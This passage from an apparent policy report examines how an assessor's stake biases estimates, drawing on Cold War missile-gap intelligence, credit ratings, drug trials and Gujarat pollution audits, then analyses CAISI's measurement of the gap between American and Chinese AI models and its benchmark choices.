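The next alarm was about intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which could carry a nuclear warhead from the Soviet Union to the United States. Until March 1957, the estimators expected the first Soviet ICBM to be ready in 1960 or 1961, which was about right. Then the Soviet Union tested an ICBM in August and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October. The estimators panicked somewhat and changed the date to 1958 or 1959. The table shows some forecasts from the following years beside Garthoff's counts.

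| Forecast | For | Soviet ICBMs predicted | Later count |
|---|---|---|---|
| National estimate, December 1957 | mid-1961 | up to 500 | 4 |
| National estimate, June 1961 | mid-1964 | up to 400 | 209 |
| Air Force, June 1961 | mid-1965 | up to 1,150 | 209 |
| National estimate, 1964 | mid-1970 | 400–700 | 1,371 |
| Air Force, 1964 | mid-1970 | 600–900 | 1,371 |

The agencies' errors differed in size. The Air Force predicted the most missiles, and the intelligence staffs of the State Department and the Joint Chiefs predicted nearly as many. The CIA's forecast was in the middle but fairly high. The Army and Navy predicted far fewer and were much closer to the truth. In September 1961, after new satellite photographs arrived, a new national estimate put the current Soviet force at only 10 to 25 launchers, which was still too high.

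The Air Force flew America's bombers and was building most of its long-range missiles, so a large Soviet force was a reason to give it more of both. The Army and Navy competed with it for money, so a small Soviet force suited them better. The services' forecasts fit these interests, but that doesn't prove that budgets shaped them. Garthoff attributes most of the general error to poor information and a habit of preparing for the worst. Estimators thought that too low a figure could lead to defeat, while too high a figure would only provide some extra insurance. The Air Force is the only agency that Garthoff faults for how it read the evidence it had.

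US intelligence services disagreed about why the Soviet Union paused its missile tests for a long time in 1958 and 1959. The CIA, Army and Navy thought the missile had problems. The Air Force thought the missile worked so well that it needed no more tests, and that the Soviet Union was already deploying it. The pause was consistent with both explanations, and the Air Force chose the one that favoured its own programmes.

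The missile forecasts suggest that forbidding comparison is not enough to keep an assessor neutral. They were estimates of a foreign force and contained no American numbers, so Kent's rule allowed them. The Air Force had a stake in them because it was a buyer of missiles, whether or not anyone wrote the comparison down. Journalists, generals and politicians knew roughly what the United States had, so they could work out the "missile gap" for themselves, and by the 1960 presidential election it was a campaign issue.

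The rule failed to prevent a very large error in the direction you would expect from the Air Force's interests. But the episode doesn't show that formal comparison would have been harmless, because the Air Force might have exaggerated further if it had also been responsible for announcing which country was ahead.

### Comparison without admitting it

After 1962 the national estimates erred in the opposite direction, predicting too few Soviet missiles. They got the current number of ICBMs about right but kept predicting that the Soviet Union would stop building. In 1964 they forecast at most 700 by mid-1970, and the actual number was almost twice that. Even the Air Force, which had the most to gain from a high figure, forecast at most 900. An agency's stake in the answer is therefore a poor guide to how far off its estimate will be, and sometimes even to whether it will be too high or too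 low.

Garthoff traces the low forecasts to an assumption about Soviet aims. Estimators thought the Soviet leaders wanted only enough missiles to deter an attack, and in 1964 the agencies stated without dissent that Moscow would not try to match the American total of missiles and bombers. The United States also said it wanted only to deter, yet it was building up to more than 1,000 ICBMs. Anyone who compared the two programmes might have asked why the Soviet Union would be content with fewer.

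The estimators also misjudged shorter-range weapons. In early 1960 they expected the Soviet Union to deploy about 250 launchers for missiles that could reach Europe and Asia but not America. It eventually deployed 709. The American analysts considered these regions peripheral because officials in Washington were most concerned about weapons that could hit the United States. Soviet planners didn't see the regions that way, since NATO's nuclear forces were close by. As late as 1963 the estimators admitted that they had difficulty understanding the Soviet reasoning, and suggested that Soviet strategic thinking was out of date.

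The analysts were in effect comparing the two sides, because they assumed that Soviet priorities resembled American ones. Comparison was not officially their job, so nobody had to write that assumption down or defend it. This is the best evidence in the record for Marshall's approach. Looking for differences between the two sides would at least have raised the question of whether their priorities matched, although nobody can know whether it would have produced a better estimate.

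By the 1970s, intelligence estimates were following the rule against net assessment less strictly. One of the most heated questions of the decade was when Soviet missiles would be accurate enough to destroy American ICBMs in their silos. The answer depended on the strength of the silos as well as on the missiles, so any prediction was a net assessment, even if it wasn't called one. Successive estimates predicted serious danger by 1982, then between 1981 and 1985, then by 1980 or 1981. Estimates in the mid-1980s moved the date to the early 1990s.

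In March 1977 the CIA officer responsible for estimates of strategic weapons sent a memo to the incoming director, Stansfield Turner, asking "What Role Should Intelligence Play in US-Soviet Net Assessments?" The agencies had evidently not settled this question in 25 years. Three years later Turner personally wrote much of the annual estimate of Soviet nuclear forces, which described the two countries as roughly equal. The Defense Intelligence Agency and all the armed services dissented from its main volume and added that the Soviet leaders might now think they were ahead.

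An earlier episode suggests that comparisons between two sides are especially exposed to pressure. By June 1969 Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, had said in public that a new version of a large Soviet missile carried several warheads that could be aimed separately. Intelligence estimators wrote in a draft that it did not. Henry Kissinger, then national security adviser, asked the CIA's director, Richard Helms, to clarify the passage. The estimators changed the wording but kept the finding, which proved correct. A few months later Laird's office objected to a paragraph in which the estimators judged that the Soviet Union could not hope to attack the United States without suffering unacceptable retaliation. This paragraph concerned the balance between the two countries rather than a Soviet weapon alone, and Helms removed it from the main text, although Garthoff says that the removal left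 the overall sense of the estimate unchanged.

These two cases fit the worry that people in power care more about a verdict on their own side's position than about a technical detail of an opponent's weapon. They also show that technical judgments can come under political pressure. But two cases are too few to establish a general rule, and Helms may just have been tired of the argument.

### Team B

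Critics had fair grounds to complain about the low forecasts of the 1960s. In the mid-1970s some members of the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outsiders, said that the estimates understated the threat from Soviet power and aims. They proposed that a second group see the same secret evidence and write a rival assessment. CIA director William Colby turned the idea down, but his successor, George Bush, accepted it in 1976, and the group became known as Team B.

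This is a sensible way to test an estimate in principle, but the organisers picked people because they already held more sceptical views of the Soviet Union. Some of the proposal's backers were also helping to found the Committee on the Present Danger, which campaigned against détente (the policy of easing tension with Moscow) and the arms control talks that went with it. The general conclusions soon leaked to the press.

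Garthoff judges that nearly all of Team B's criticisms were wrong, and that its specific corrections always made the Soviet threat look larger. Team B predicted that the Soviet Union would have about 500 new Backfire bombers by 1984, but it had 235. The team expected a mobile anti-missile system, which never appeared. It saw an ominous sign in American intelligence's failure to find a new Soviet method of detecting submarines, though the simplest explanation was that no such method existed. It also described Soviet military spending as a relentless build-up, but the CIA later learned that Soviet leaders had slowed its growth at about that time.

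The official estimators also overestimated Soviet strength in this period. From 1978 to 1985, even the lowest figure in their range for Soviet warheads was above the true number. Between 1977 and 1980 they overrated the accuracy of Soviet missiles, though Garthoff attributes this to misleadingly good test results, not to Team B. If both teams erred in the same direction, the choice of Team B's members can't be the whole explanation for its mistakes. Fear of underestimating the Soviets again, after the low forecasts of the 1960s, probably affected both teams.

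Team B is still a warning for anyone who wants a second body to check an assessor's work. Both teams had access to the same evidence, but Team B had been recruited to reach a particular kind of conclusion. A government that doubted its AI institute's figures could do the same by appointing a review panel made up entirely of people who had already said the country was losing.

### What corrected the errors

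New evidence did the most to correct overestimates of Soviet forces. Photographs from U-2 spy planes let the CIA study Soviet aircraft factories, and by 1958 it had shown that the bomber gap was exaggerated. Satellite photographs did the same for the missile gap in 1961. Even agencies that hoped to buy more weapons had trouble disputing photographs of empty ground.

Estimates could sometimes be corrected without satellites, when one agency had the standing to ask its rivals how they had reached their figures. In January 1960 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that the armed forces had 3,624,000 members and would shrink by a third. The American estimate was 4,325,000. Some CIA analysts suspected that Khrushchev was telling the truth, and the director, Allen Dulles, ordered a new study. Each American service then submitted a figure for its Soviet counterpart, and the total exceeded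 even the old estimate. The CIA asked the services to justify their figures in detail, and in many cases they could not. The new estimate described Khrushchev's figure as substantially correct.

Recorded dissent also helped, but more slowly. The lower Army and Navy forecasts were on record throughout the missile gap, so readers who distrusted the Air Force had an alternative. When Helms deleted the paragraph about retaliation in 1969, the State Department's intelligence bureau restored it as a dissent, so readers still saw it. But dissent is no evidence that a view is right. For about thirty years, the Air Force recorded its view in most of the relevant estimates that Moscow sought decisive military superiority, and Garthoff finds no evidence that Soviet leaders ever thought this attainable.

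Garthoff thinks the CIA had probably the best record of all the agencies and the least institutional stake in the answer. Schmitt is less convinced of its independence. For much of the Cold War the CIA saw itself as the corrective to the Pentagon and owed much of its prestige to that role, which gave it a stake in finding the Pentagon wrong. Analysts also grow attached to views they have published. In the early 1980s Secretary of State Alexander Haig said the Soviet Union was behind international terrorism. According to Robert Gates, who later became CIA director, the analysts at first set out to prove Haig wrong instead of examining the whole question, and their early drafts left out well-documented Soviet support for terrorist groups.

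This somewhat weakens the idea that a separate organisation will be neutral, but it does less to weaken the case for having several organisations. The Air Force, the Army and the CIA stood to gain from different answers, so each had a reason to look for the others' mistakes.

A correction may also do little good if the people who used the old figure feel no duty to announce the new one. From 1976 the CIA estimated that Soviet military spending was growing by 4 or 5% a year, and both the Carter and Reagan administrations cited the supposed gap when they asked for larger budgets. In 1982 its analysts found that the true rate was about 2%, with almost no growth in spending on weapons, a finding that went against the Reagan administration's interests. The government disclosed this quietly to a congressional committee the next year, and Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, stopped mentioning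 the subject.

### From missiles to AI models

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge University, and Christian Ruhl, of the philanthropic adviser Founders Pledge, applied this history to AI in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2022. They warned policymakers to be wary of claims that a new arms race had begun. Their main examples included the missile gap and the American effort to build an atomic bomb before Nazi Germany, which gave up any serious attempt to make one during the war. In both cases, Americans believed they were in a close race, but their opponent was far behind.

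Garthoff's history adds a reason why overestimating an opponent can harm even the side that wins. The estimators treated Soviet forces as fixed and hardly considered that Moscow might be reacting to what Washington did. From 1963 to 1967, the United States added 1,060 long-range missiles and bombers. Over the next five years, the Soviet Union added 1,050. Those totals don't prove that one build-up caused the other, but they are a reason to doubt that an overestimate is a harmless precaution. An AI company that cuts safety tests because it overrates a rival may likewise push the rival to cut its own.

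AI assessors have some advantages over the analysts who estimated Soviet missile numbers. The belief in a missile gap lasted about four years because nobody could see into the Soviet Union. Testers had results for Kimi K3 within a week of its release, and anyone with enough computing power can repeat such a test on an open-weight model, so a wrong claim about a released model can be corrected quickly. A model that a company has built but not released is the closest equivalent to a hidden missile site, because outside assessors have to rely on rumour or on what the company chooses to tell them.

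The US government has a harder time assessing its own side in AI than it did in the Cold War. The Pentagon owned its missiles and knew how many it had, but the strongest American AI models belong to private companies, and parts of the government can be slow to get access, as happened with Claude Mythos. To make a proper net assessment of AI, a government office would need to collect secrets from its own country's firms as well as from abroad, and the firms might fear that it would share their secrets with a regulator or a competitor.

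Kent's rule is also hard to apply to AI testing. Analysts could count Soviet missiles without reference to American ones, but a model's score on a hacking test means little without another model's score on the same test. Staff who test both models will know which did better, whatever they are allowed to publish.

The most important difference between comparing missiles and comparing AI may be that AI has nothing to count. The argument over Soviet ICBMs ended because there was a true number, which was four. Kimi K3 was ahead in one kind of coding but behind at hacking, so historians with access to every file could still disagree about who was leading in July 2026. An assessor who had slanted the answer at the time would never be proved wrong by evidence as clear as a satellite photograph.

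## How much does a stake in the answer bias an assessment?

In the late 1950s, the US Air Force overestimated the number of Soviet missiles at a time when it wanted more missiles of its own. But it also had poor information, so we can't tell how much of the error came from its stake in the answer. Researchers in other fields have found ways to estimate the effect of such a stake. Some compare what people with different interests conclude about the same country or the same drug. Others check forecasts against what later happened, or change who pays the assessor and see whether the assessments change. None of this work is about AI, so applying it to AI testing takes some inference.

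### Judging one's own country

Credit-rating agencies estimate how likely a government is to repay its debts. The three biggest are American, but China, Japan, Germany, Canada and Cyprus also have agencies. Many of these agencies rate the same countries, including their own. *The Home Bias in Sovereign Ratings* (Fuchs and Gehring) collected the ratings that nine agencies gave to 143 countries between 1990 and mid-2013, and converted the letter grades to a 21-point scale with AAA at the top.

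A country's income, growth, debt, past defaults, political stability and similar characteristics were used to estimate the credit rating it deserved, and they explained 86% of the variation in ratings. A rating agency's home country scored 0.95 points higher on average than other countries with the same characteristics, almost a full grade. From September 2008, when the financial crisis made investors more nervous about government debt, the advantage was 1.7 points. A difference of one grade can affect a country's borrowing costs, because some funds aren't allowed to buy bonds rated below a certain level.

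The United States might deserve a better grade for reasons that these predictions miss, such as the dollar's role as the world's reserve currency. Fuchs and Gehring therefore also compared the grades that different agencies gave the same country at the same time, and still found the home advantage. The dollar's role is the same whichever agency does the grading, so it can't explain a difference between an American agency's grade and a Chinese one's.

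Agencies don't seem to have rated their own countries higher because they knew more about them. If they had, an agency with an office abroad should also have rated its host country more generously, but offices made no measurable difference. Home agencies also seemed to react to changes in their own country more slowly than foreign agencies did. Language was a better explanation. Agencies gave higher grades to countries with languages close to their own, and once the researchers accounted for this, the extra advantage of the home country was no longer statistically significant. Surveys had asked Germans how much they trusted people from other European countries, and for the German agency, Feri, this trust accounted for most of the effect of language. The analysts probably believed their own ratings, and saw less risk in places that felt familiar.

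Self-interest may also have played some part. Credit rating agencies rated countries more favorably when their home country's banks had a lot of money at risk there, although the effect was small. Governments also have some power over agencies. Standard & Poor's claimed that the US government sued it for $5 billion in retaliation for taking away the country's AAA rating in 2011. Still, the bias has limits, since Standard & Poor's did downgrade its own home country.

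The home-country figure is based on only nine agencies in six countries, and it may be too low, because an agency that already gives its own country AAA can't rate it higher. Fuchs and Gehring also couldn't rule out that home agencies had useful private information. They compared how agencies treated their own country and others, but didn't check the ratings against later defaults, so their results could mean that agencies are too generous at home or too harsh abroad. Either would distort a ranking of countries.

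Budget forecasts can be checked against outcomes, as the economist Jeffrey Frankel did for 33 countries in *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications* (2011). Governments overestimated their budget balance by an average of 0.2% of GDP one year ahead, 0.8% two years ahead and 1.5% three years ahead, according to NBER's *Over-Optimism in Official Budget Agencies' Forecasts*. Frankel attributes the increase to greater uncertainty, which leaves more room for wishful thinking. His figure for the United States, quoted by the Mercatus Center, was about 3% of GDP at three years. The bias was also larger during booms, when it is easy to assume that good times will last.

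An unexpected recession makes even an honest forecaster look too optimistic, and most of the forecasts in this research date from 1999 to 2011, which includes the financial crisis. Private forecasters are a useful check because the same events surprised them. In a sample of 26 countries, official forecasts for one and two years ahead were still more optimistic on average than private ones, so unexpected events don't fully explain the optimism.

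The European Union's limit on deficits, 3% of GDP, seems to have worsened the bias in official forecasts. *Bias in Official Fiscal Forecasts* reports that most euro countries over the limit forecast every year, until the crisis of 2010, that they would soon be under it. An optimistic forecast is an easy way to comply with a rule about future deficits. In the eurozone, the bias has been smaller where an independent institution supplies the forecasts. But a government that sets up such an institution may already be more careful than others, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference is due to the institution.

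### Testing one's own product against a rival's

Drug companies often pay for trials that compare their own product with a competitor's. *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (Heres and colleagues, 2006) examined 42 reports of such trials, all of newer schizophrenia drugs, 33 of which drug companies had sponsored. The researchers took the summaries of 30 sponsored trials, replaced the drugs' names with "DRUG A" and "DRUG B", and hid the doses. Two doctors who didn't know who had paid for each trial then judged which drug the summary favoured. They picked the sponsor's drug in 27 of the 30. Trials of the same two drugs reached opposite conclusions depending on which company had paid. Peer review made no visible difference, since the sponsor's drug won in 19 of the 21 peer-reviewed trials.

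Heres and colleagues read the full reports and found a series of choices that could have helped the sponsor. They did not accuse the companies of inventing data. They thought most of the problems were subtle and unintentional, and that sponsored trials often had better methods than independent ones.

The choice of dose was one way a drug trial could put a rival drug at a disadvantage. Studies in the mid-1990s suggested that risperidone works best at 4 to 8 milligrams a day, and that higher doses bring more side effects without more benefit. Its manufacturer used 2 to 6 milligrams in some of its own trials, while competitors' trials allowed up to 12. For olanzapine, the dose was often too low, because trials capped it at 15 milligrams when the most effective dose was 20. In both cases, accurately reported measurements could still give an unfair picture of the rival drug.

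The choice of patients could have a similar effect. Risperidone had been on sale for more than five years when some of the newer drugs appeared, so some patients had probably already tried it without success. Including them in a trial of risperidone against a newer drug would favor the newer one, yet the reports seldom mentioned excluding them. Some trials were designed to show only that the sponsor's drug was no worse than its rival, and the drug could meet that standard with just over 60% of the rival's effect. Other reports described results that favored the sponsor in detail but mentioned bad ones only briefly at the end, or omitted them.

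This evidence is circumstantial. Heres and colleagues call this part of their analysis speculative, because only a "remake" of a trial without the suspect choice could show whether it had changed the result. Some of the winners may also have been better drugs. *A Meta-Analysis of Head-to-Head Comparisons of Second-Generation Antipsychotics* pooled 78 studies with 13,558 participants. Olanzapine reduced symptoms more than risperidone or quetiapine did, and risperidone reduced them more than quetiapine did. These results support two of the three wins in the title of Heres and colleagues' paper, and only quetiapine's win over olanzapine looks wrong.

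*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) separates a drug's quality from its sponsor's influence by comparing trials of the same drugs with different sponsors. Companies with different interests often test exactly the same combination of drugs, and if one drug is really better, it should win by about the same margin whoever pays for the trial. Oostrom started with 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics, according to ScienceBlog, and found that a drug looked substantially more effective when its manufacturer sponsored the trial.

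The differences Oostrom could observe between trials did not explain this, which somewhat weakens the idea that doses and patient selection were to blame. Selective publication mattered more. Suppose two companies sell equally good drugs and each runs ten trials against the other's. By chance, each drug wins about half of its maker's trials. If both companies publish only their wins, doctors will read about ten honest reports, and the sponsor's drug will come first in all of them. Oostrom thinks pre-registration, which means putting a trial on a public list before it starts, may help because others can then see which results were never published.

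### Depending on the client

Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, has required its dirtier factories to submit a yearly pollution audit since 1996. Each plant used to choose and pay its own auditor, as companies do for financial audits almost everywhere. Everyone involved agreed that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, but a proper audit of a typical textile factory cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors probably skipped some of the measurements.

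Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the state's pollution regulator. They randomly chose about half of 473 plants, assigned auditors to them at random, and paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings. In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy, with 52,500 rupees for the auditors whose readings were closest to the repeat measurements and 35,000 for those whose readings were furthest away. The other plants kept the old system, and the engineers also checked some of them near the end of the experiment.

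Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. The new arrangement cut these false reports by about 80%. The pattern is clearest in the readings for airborne particles. An auditor who makes up a number has good reason to put it just below the limit, so that the plant passes without looking suspiciously clean. The table shows the share of readings between 75% and 100% of the limit.

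| Arrangement | Auditors' readings | Repeat readings |
|---|---|---|
| Plant chose and paid the auditor | 73% | 19% |
| Auditor assigned by lot and paid from a central fund | 39% | 14% |

Audit firms that worked under both systems at once were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from honest auditors volunteering for the scheme. The problem remained, however, since 39% is still far above 14%.

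The factories responded by polluting less. This result is less certain because it depends heavily on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and the estimated reduction falls by almost half when the most extreme readings are capped. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by the researchers' own network, J-PAL, describes a 28% cut in air and water pollutants, but in the original paper the drop in air pollution alone was too small to distinguish from chance.

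The experiment can't show which change mattered most, because the researchers introduced them as a package. But the pollution levels that auditors reported rose sharply when the accuracy bonus began in the second year, so the bonus probably added something to the other changes. The trial lasted only two years in one state, and Duflo and colleagues warn that its effects might fade, for example if the people checking the auditors' work begin to collude with them.

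The blogger gulzar05 (2015) objected instead that the old system was such a poor baseline that anything would have beaten it. Some Indian states already used independent, randomly assigned auditors for small public works such as school buildings. That is a fair reason not to expect an 80% improvement elsewhere. But the old system was real and had lasted more than a decade, and the blogger thought the study had helped overcome resistance to reform inside the regulator. The regulator approved changes in 2012 and issued a revised scheme in January 2015, according to 3ie, which supported the research. Software now assigns the auditors across the state.

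### Would a ban on comparison have helped?

Auditors in Gujarat measured each factory against a fixed legal pollution limit, not against other factories, and more than a quarter of their readings were falsely favourable. Finance ministries' forecasts were too optimistic even though the ministries didn't have to rank their country against its neighbours. If an AI institute has a stake in the answer, forbidding it to compare countries would not reduce these kinds of bias.

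Comparison probably gives a biased assessor more ways to skew the result. A company that tests its drug against a placebo chooses the dose of its own drug. If it tests against a rival's drug instead, it also chooses which rival and what dose, and a bad dose for the rival helps it as much as a good dose for itself. But none of these studies gave the same people the same task with and without a comparison, so they don't show how much bias comparison adds, which is the figure that would help most in deciding whether to separate the two jobs.

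The studies suggest that the right remedy depends on the source of the bias. The Gujarat auditors must often have known that their figures were false, and they changed their behaviour once lying no longer benefited them. Better incentives would probably do less for a rating analyst who sincerely trusts familiar countries more. Fuchs and Gehring instead want regulators to require ratings from more than one agency, ideally from different countries and cultures, so that the agencies' biases partly cancel out.

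### From drugs and factories to AI models

Random rechecks should work at least as well for AI as they did for pollution. In Gujarat, the typical recheck of an assigned auditor came ten days after the audit, and a factory's pollution can change in that time. An open-weight model stays the same, so a recheck months later should give the same scores, apart from random variation between runs. Closed models are harder to recheck because developers update and withdraw them, but a tester who expects others to repeat the work still has a reason to be careful.

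The Gujarat experiment is most relevant to AI companies that choose and pay outside testers to examine their own models. Ministers fund government institutes, whose most likely stake is national, so the study of credit ratings is a closer match for them. Assigning models to testers at random would stop a developer from picking a lenient tester, but it wouldn't remove an American tester's national stake when assessing a Chinese model. Joint testing by two countries wouldn't always correct for national bias either. Britain and the United States, whose institutes tested Kimi K3 together, are close allies with a common language, so judging by the ratings study, their institutes may share some of the same sympathies.

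How much such sympathies can bias an assessment depends on the evidence. Fuchs and Gehring distinguish hard information, such as published statistics, from soft information, such as what officials say in meetings, and they expect familiarity to matter more for the soft kind. A score on a hacking test is fairly hard information, while a developer's assurances about its safeguards and rumours about its unreleased model are soft. Frankel's results also suggest that forecasts deserve more suspicion than measurements, so a government's claim about who will lead in AI in three years deserves less trust than its report of a test it ran last week.

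The studies give good reason to expect some bias when an AI assessor has a stake in the answer, but little basis for estimating its size. Nobody can convert a grade on a credit scale into months of capability lag, and the 29% figure from Gujarat was measured in a badly run market where auditors competed to please their clients.

Repeating a test also does not correct bias in its design. If a company gives its rival's drug at too high a dose, an honest laboratory that follows the same plan will get the same unfair result. In AI testing, the closest equivalent to the dose is the set-up, including the time, tools and instructions a model gets. Heres and colleagues suggest asking the competitor to recommend the dose for its own drug, and AI testers could ask each developer how best to run its model.

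The choice of benchmark is harder to deal with. Suppose one model scores 80 in coding and 40 in hacking, while another scores 60 in both. If coding counts for 60% of the total, the first model wins 64 to 60. If hacking counts for 60%, it loses 56 to 60. Both results use the same accurate scores. The right weighting depends on what the reader wants to know, which more data about the models can't settle.

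Announcing the benchmarks in advance, as CAISI did before it tested DeepSeek V4, prevents a tester from dropping the ones that give unwelcome results, but it doesn't prevent bias if the tester can guess the results when choosing the benchmarks. Heres and colleagues give the example of a company that sponsors a trial comparing weight gain on its own drug, already known to have little effect on weight, with weight gain on a drug known to cause it. Similarly, by late July 2026, a tester could have made Kimi K3 look strong by choosing a test of front-end coding, or weak by choosing a test of hacking.

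## How is the gap between American and Chinese AI models measured?

The best-known estimate of how far Chinese AI trails American AI is CAISI's from May 2026, which put DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind. The choice of tests explains much of that figure, since the benchmarks DeepSeek chose had suggested a gap of only two months. CAISI published its scores on nine benchmarks and an outline of its method, so outsiders can redo some of the arithmetic and see where the other six months came from.

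### From test results to one score

CAISI adapted item response theory, a method that psychologists use to work out from exam results how able each student is and how hard each question is. CAISI treats AI models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the model's chance of solving the task is

σ(θ − δ) = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ)).

A model has a 50% chance of solving a task when its ability equals the task's difficulty. Nobody knows the abilities or difficulties in advance, so a computer looks for the values that best fit the record of which models solved which tasks. CAISI used results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks. It gave equal weight to each of five domains (hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and to each benchmark within a domain.

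CAISI rates models' ability on a scale like the one used for chess players, on which 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800, a gap of 460 points, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task are 10^(460/400), or about 14, times DeepSeek's. If DeepSeek solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1 and GPT-5.5's are about 14 to 1, which is a success rate of about 93%.

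The same ratio gives a different lead on easy and hard tasks. GPT-5.5 should succeed about 61% of the time on tasks where DeepSeek succeeds 10% of the time, a lead of 51 percentage points, but about 99% of the time where DeepSeek succeeds 90% of the time, only 9 points more. A benchmark that is easy for both models therefore can't show much of a gap, even if there is a large one.

CAISI chose the simplest version of the method, partly because it predicted results well. This version assumes that each model has a single level of ability across all kinds of task. DeepSeek V4 fits that assumption poorly, since it tied with GPT-5.5 on one mathematics test but solved less than half as many hacking problems. When a model is this uneven, its overall score depends heavily on how much weight each subject gets.

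### From a score to months

OpenAI released GPT-5, the closest American match for DeepSeek V4, on 7 August 2025, about eight and a half months before V4 came out. CAISI also drew a trend line through each country's successive best models, and the American line was about eight months ahead of the Chinese one.

If GPT-5's score was also close to 800, the American frontier rose by about 54 points a month between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. At that rate, the margin of error CAISI gives for DeepSeek's score, 28 points either way, would equal only about two weeks of progress. But that margin covers only chance variation in the results, not the possibility that a different set of benchmarks would have given a different score.

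Converting a score gap into months is less certain than measuring the scores, because scores rise in jumps when companies release new models. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 describes three ways to measure the lag. Suppose the best American model scores 100 in January, a new one scores 110 in July, and a Chinese model scores 104 in September. The lag is two months if measured from the nearest American model above the Chinese one, and eight months if measured from the nearest one below. A straight line between the two American models would reach 104 in mid-March, giving a lag of about five and a half months. scaling01 prefers fitted lines because the other two methods systematically understate or overstate the gap.

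### Where the other six months came from

The table gives CAISI's scores for DeepSeek V4 and three American models, as the percentage of tasks solved.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 |
| FrontierScience | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 100 | 92 | 90 | 97 |
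| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96 | 95 | 93 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 99 | 94 | 92 | 96 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs) | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | 79 | 63 | no result | 46 |
| CTF-Archive (hacking) | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 |

GPT-5.5 leads DeepSeek by an average of 4 points on the first six benchmarks and 35 on the last three. Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, averages slightly below DeepSeek on the first six and 16 points above it on the last three. Someone who ran only the first six would think DeepSeek was about level with an American model less than three months old.

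Both models scored so high on the mathematics tests that there was almost no room for a difference to show. OTIS-AIME has 30 problems, so GPT-5.5's 3-point lead amounts to about one problem. But high scores can't fully explain the small gaps, because GPT-5.5 led by only 7 points on SWE-Bench Verified and 5 on FrontierScience, where both models missed about a fifth of the tasks or more.

The measured gap also depends on how the benchmarks are weighted. A plain average of the nine scores puts GPT-5.5 about 14 points ahead. Weighting domains equally, as CAISI does, raises the lead to 20 points, because ARC-AGI-2 and CTF-Archive each count as a whole domain while the three mathematics tests share one. These averages only roughly approximate CAISI's fit, which used seven more benchmarks and worked with odds.

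### Trained for the test, or weaker at the task?

DeepSeek may have trained on public test questions, or on very similar tasks, which could explain the uneven scores. Two of the three benchmarks with wide gaps used unpublished questions. One is PortBench, which asks a model to rewrite a program in a different programming language. CAISI built it and keeps its tasks private. The other is ARC-AGI-2, and the ARC Prize Foundation holds the questions that CAISI used.

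*How far behind are open models?*, a post on LessWrong, found a similar pattern in 17 benchmarks. The analysts set score thresholds on each benchmark and measured how long open-weight models took to reach them after the first closed model did. They put open-weight models 8 to 10 months behind on private benchmarks but only 4 to 6 months on public ones. They suspect that some developers of open-weight models fail to filter test questions out of their training data, or tune their models to do well on the tests. They think the gap in real work is probably even larger, though they call this speculation.

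But the widest gap, 39 points, is on CTF-Archive, which CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes as a public set of 285 hacking challenges taken from a platform at Arizona State University. DeepSeek's score on it is less certain than the others, because CAISI ran only some of the tasks and estimated the rest with its statistical model.

The scores of GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, are further evidence against attributing DeepSeek's low PortBench score entirely to training for public tests. GPT-5.4 mini scored 73 on SWE-Bench Verified and 41 on PortBench, almost the same as DeepSeek's 74 and 44. OpenAI may have tuned its small model to public tests as well. Or PortBench may be better at separating the strongest models from the rest, in which case a low score on it is not a sign that a developer has trained for the other tests.

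An earlier evaluation supports the same conclusion. In December 2025 CAISI reported on Kimi K2 Thinking, then the most capable Chinese model it had tested, but did not give a lag in months. The model scored 93.1% on a mathematics test, against 91.8% for GPT-5. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, it scored 40% against GPT-5's 73.5%, and was also behind Opus 4, an American model more than five months older. Cybench is published, so held-back questions can't explain that gap. Chinese models seem to have been closer to the American frontier in mathematics than in long practical tasks such as hacking.

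So both explanations are probably partly right. Comparing scores on SWE-Bench Verified and PortBench doesn't settle the question, because the two benchmarks differ in the kind of task as well as in whether the answers are public. A better test would be to write new questions in the style of an old public benchmark and see whether DeepSeek's score falls more than the American models' scores.

A commenter in the forum discussion *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind* leaned towards training as the explanation, but also suggested, less charitably, that the US government was reporting that US models do best on tests only it can run. The commenter would not be surprised if a Chinese-led comparison reached the opposite conclusion. That criticism is fair for PortBench, since as of May CAISI had promised but not yet published a detailed description of it. It doesn't apply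 to the other two benchmarks. Removing PortBench from the weighted average would reduce GPT-5.5's lead only from 20 points to about 17.

ARC-AGI-2 may favour American models for a different reason. Testing a closed model means sending the questions through its developer's service, where they could end up in later training data. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 on servers it controlled, so DeepSeek never received the questions. The LessWrong post therefore warns that this benchmark may overstate the gap.

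CAISI had fixed its benchmark suite in advance, but it had tested DeepSeek's earlier models in 2025, so its staff could probably guess which kinds of task V4 would do badly on. CAISI was more selective in presenting the results than in choosing the suite. One chart shows the benchmarks that DeepSeek reported beside some from CAISI's suite that the caption describes as ones on which DeepSeek lags.

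### Settings and prices

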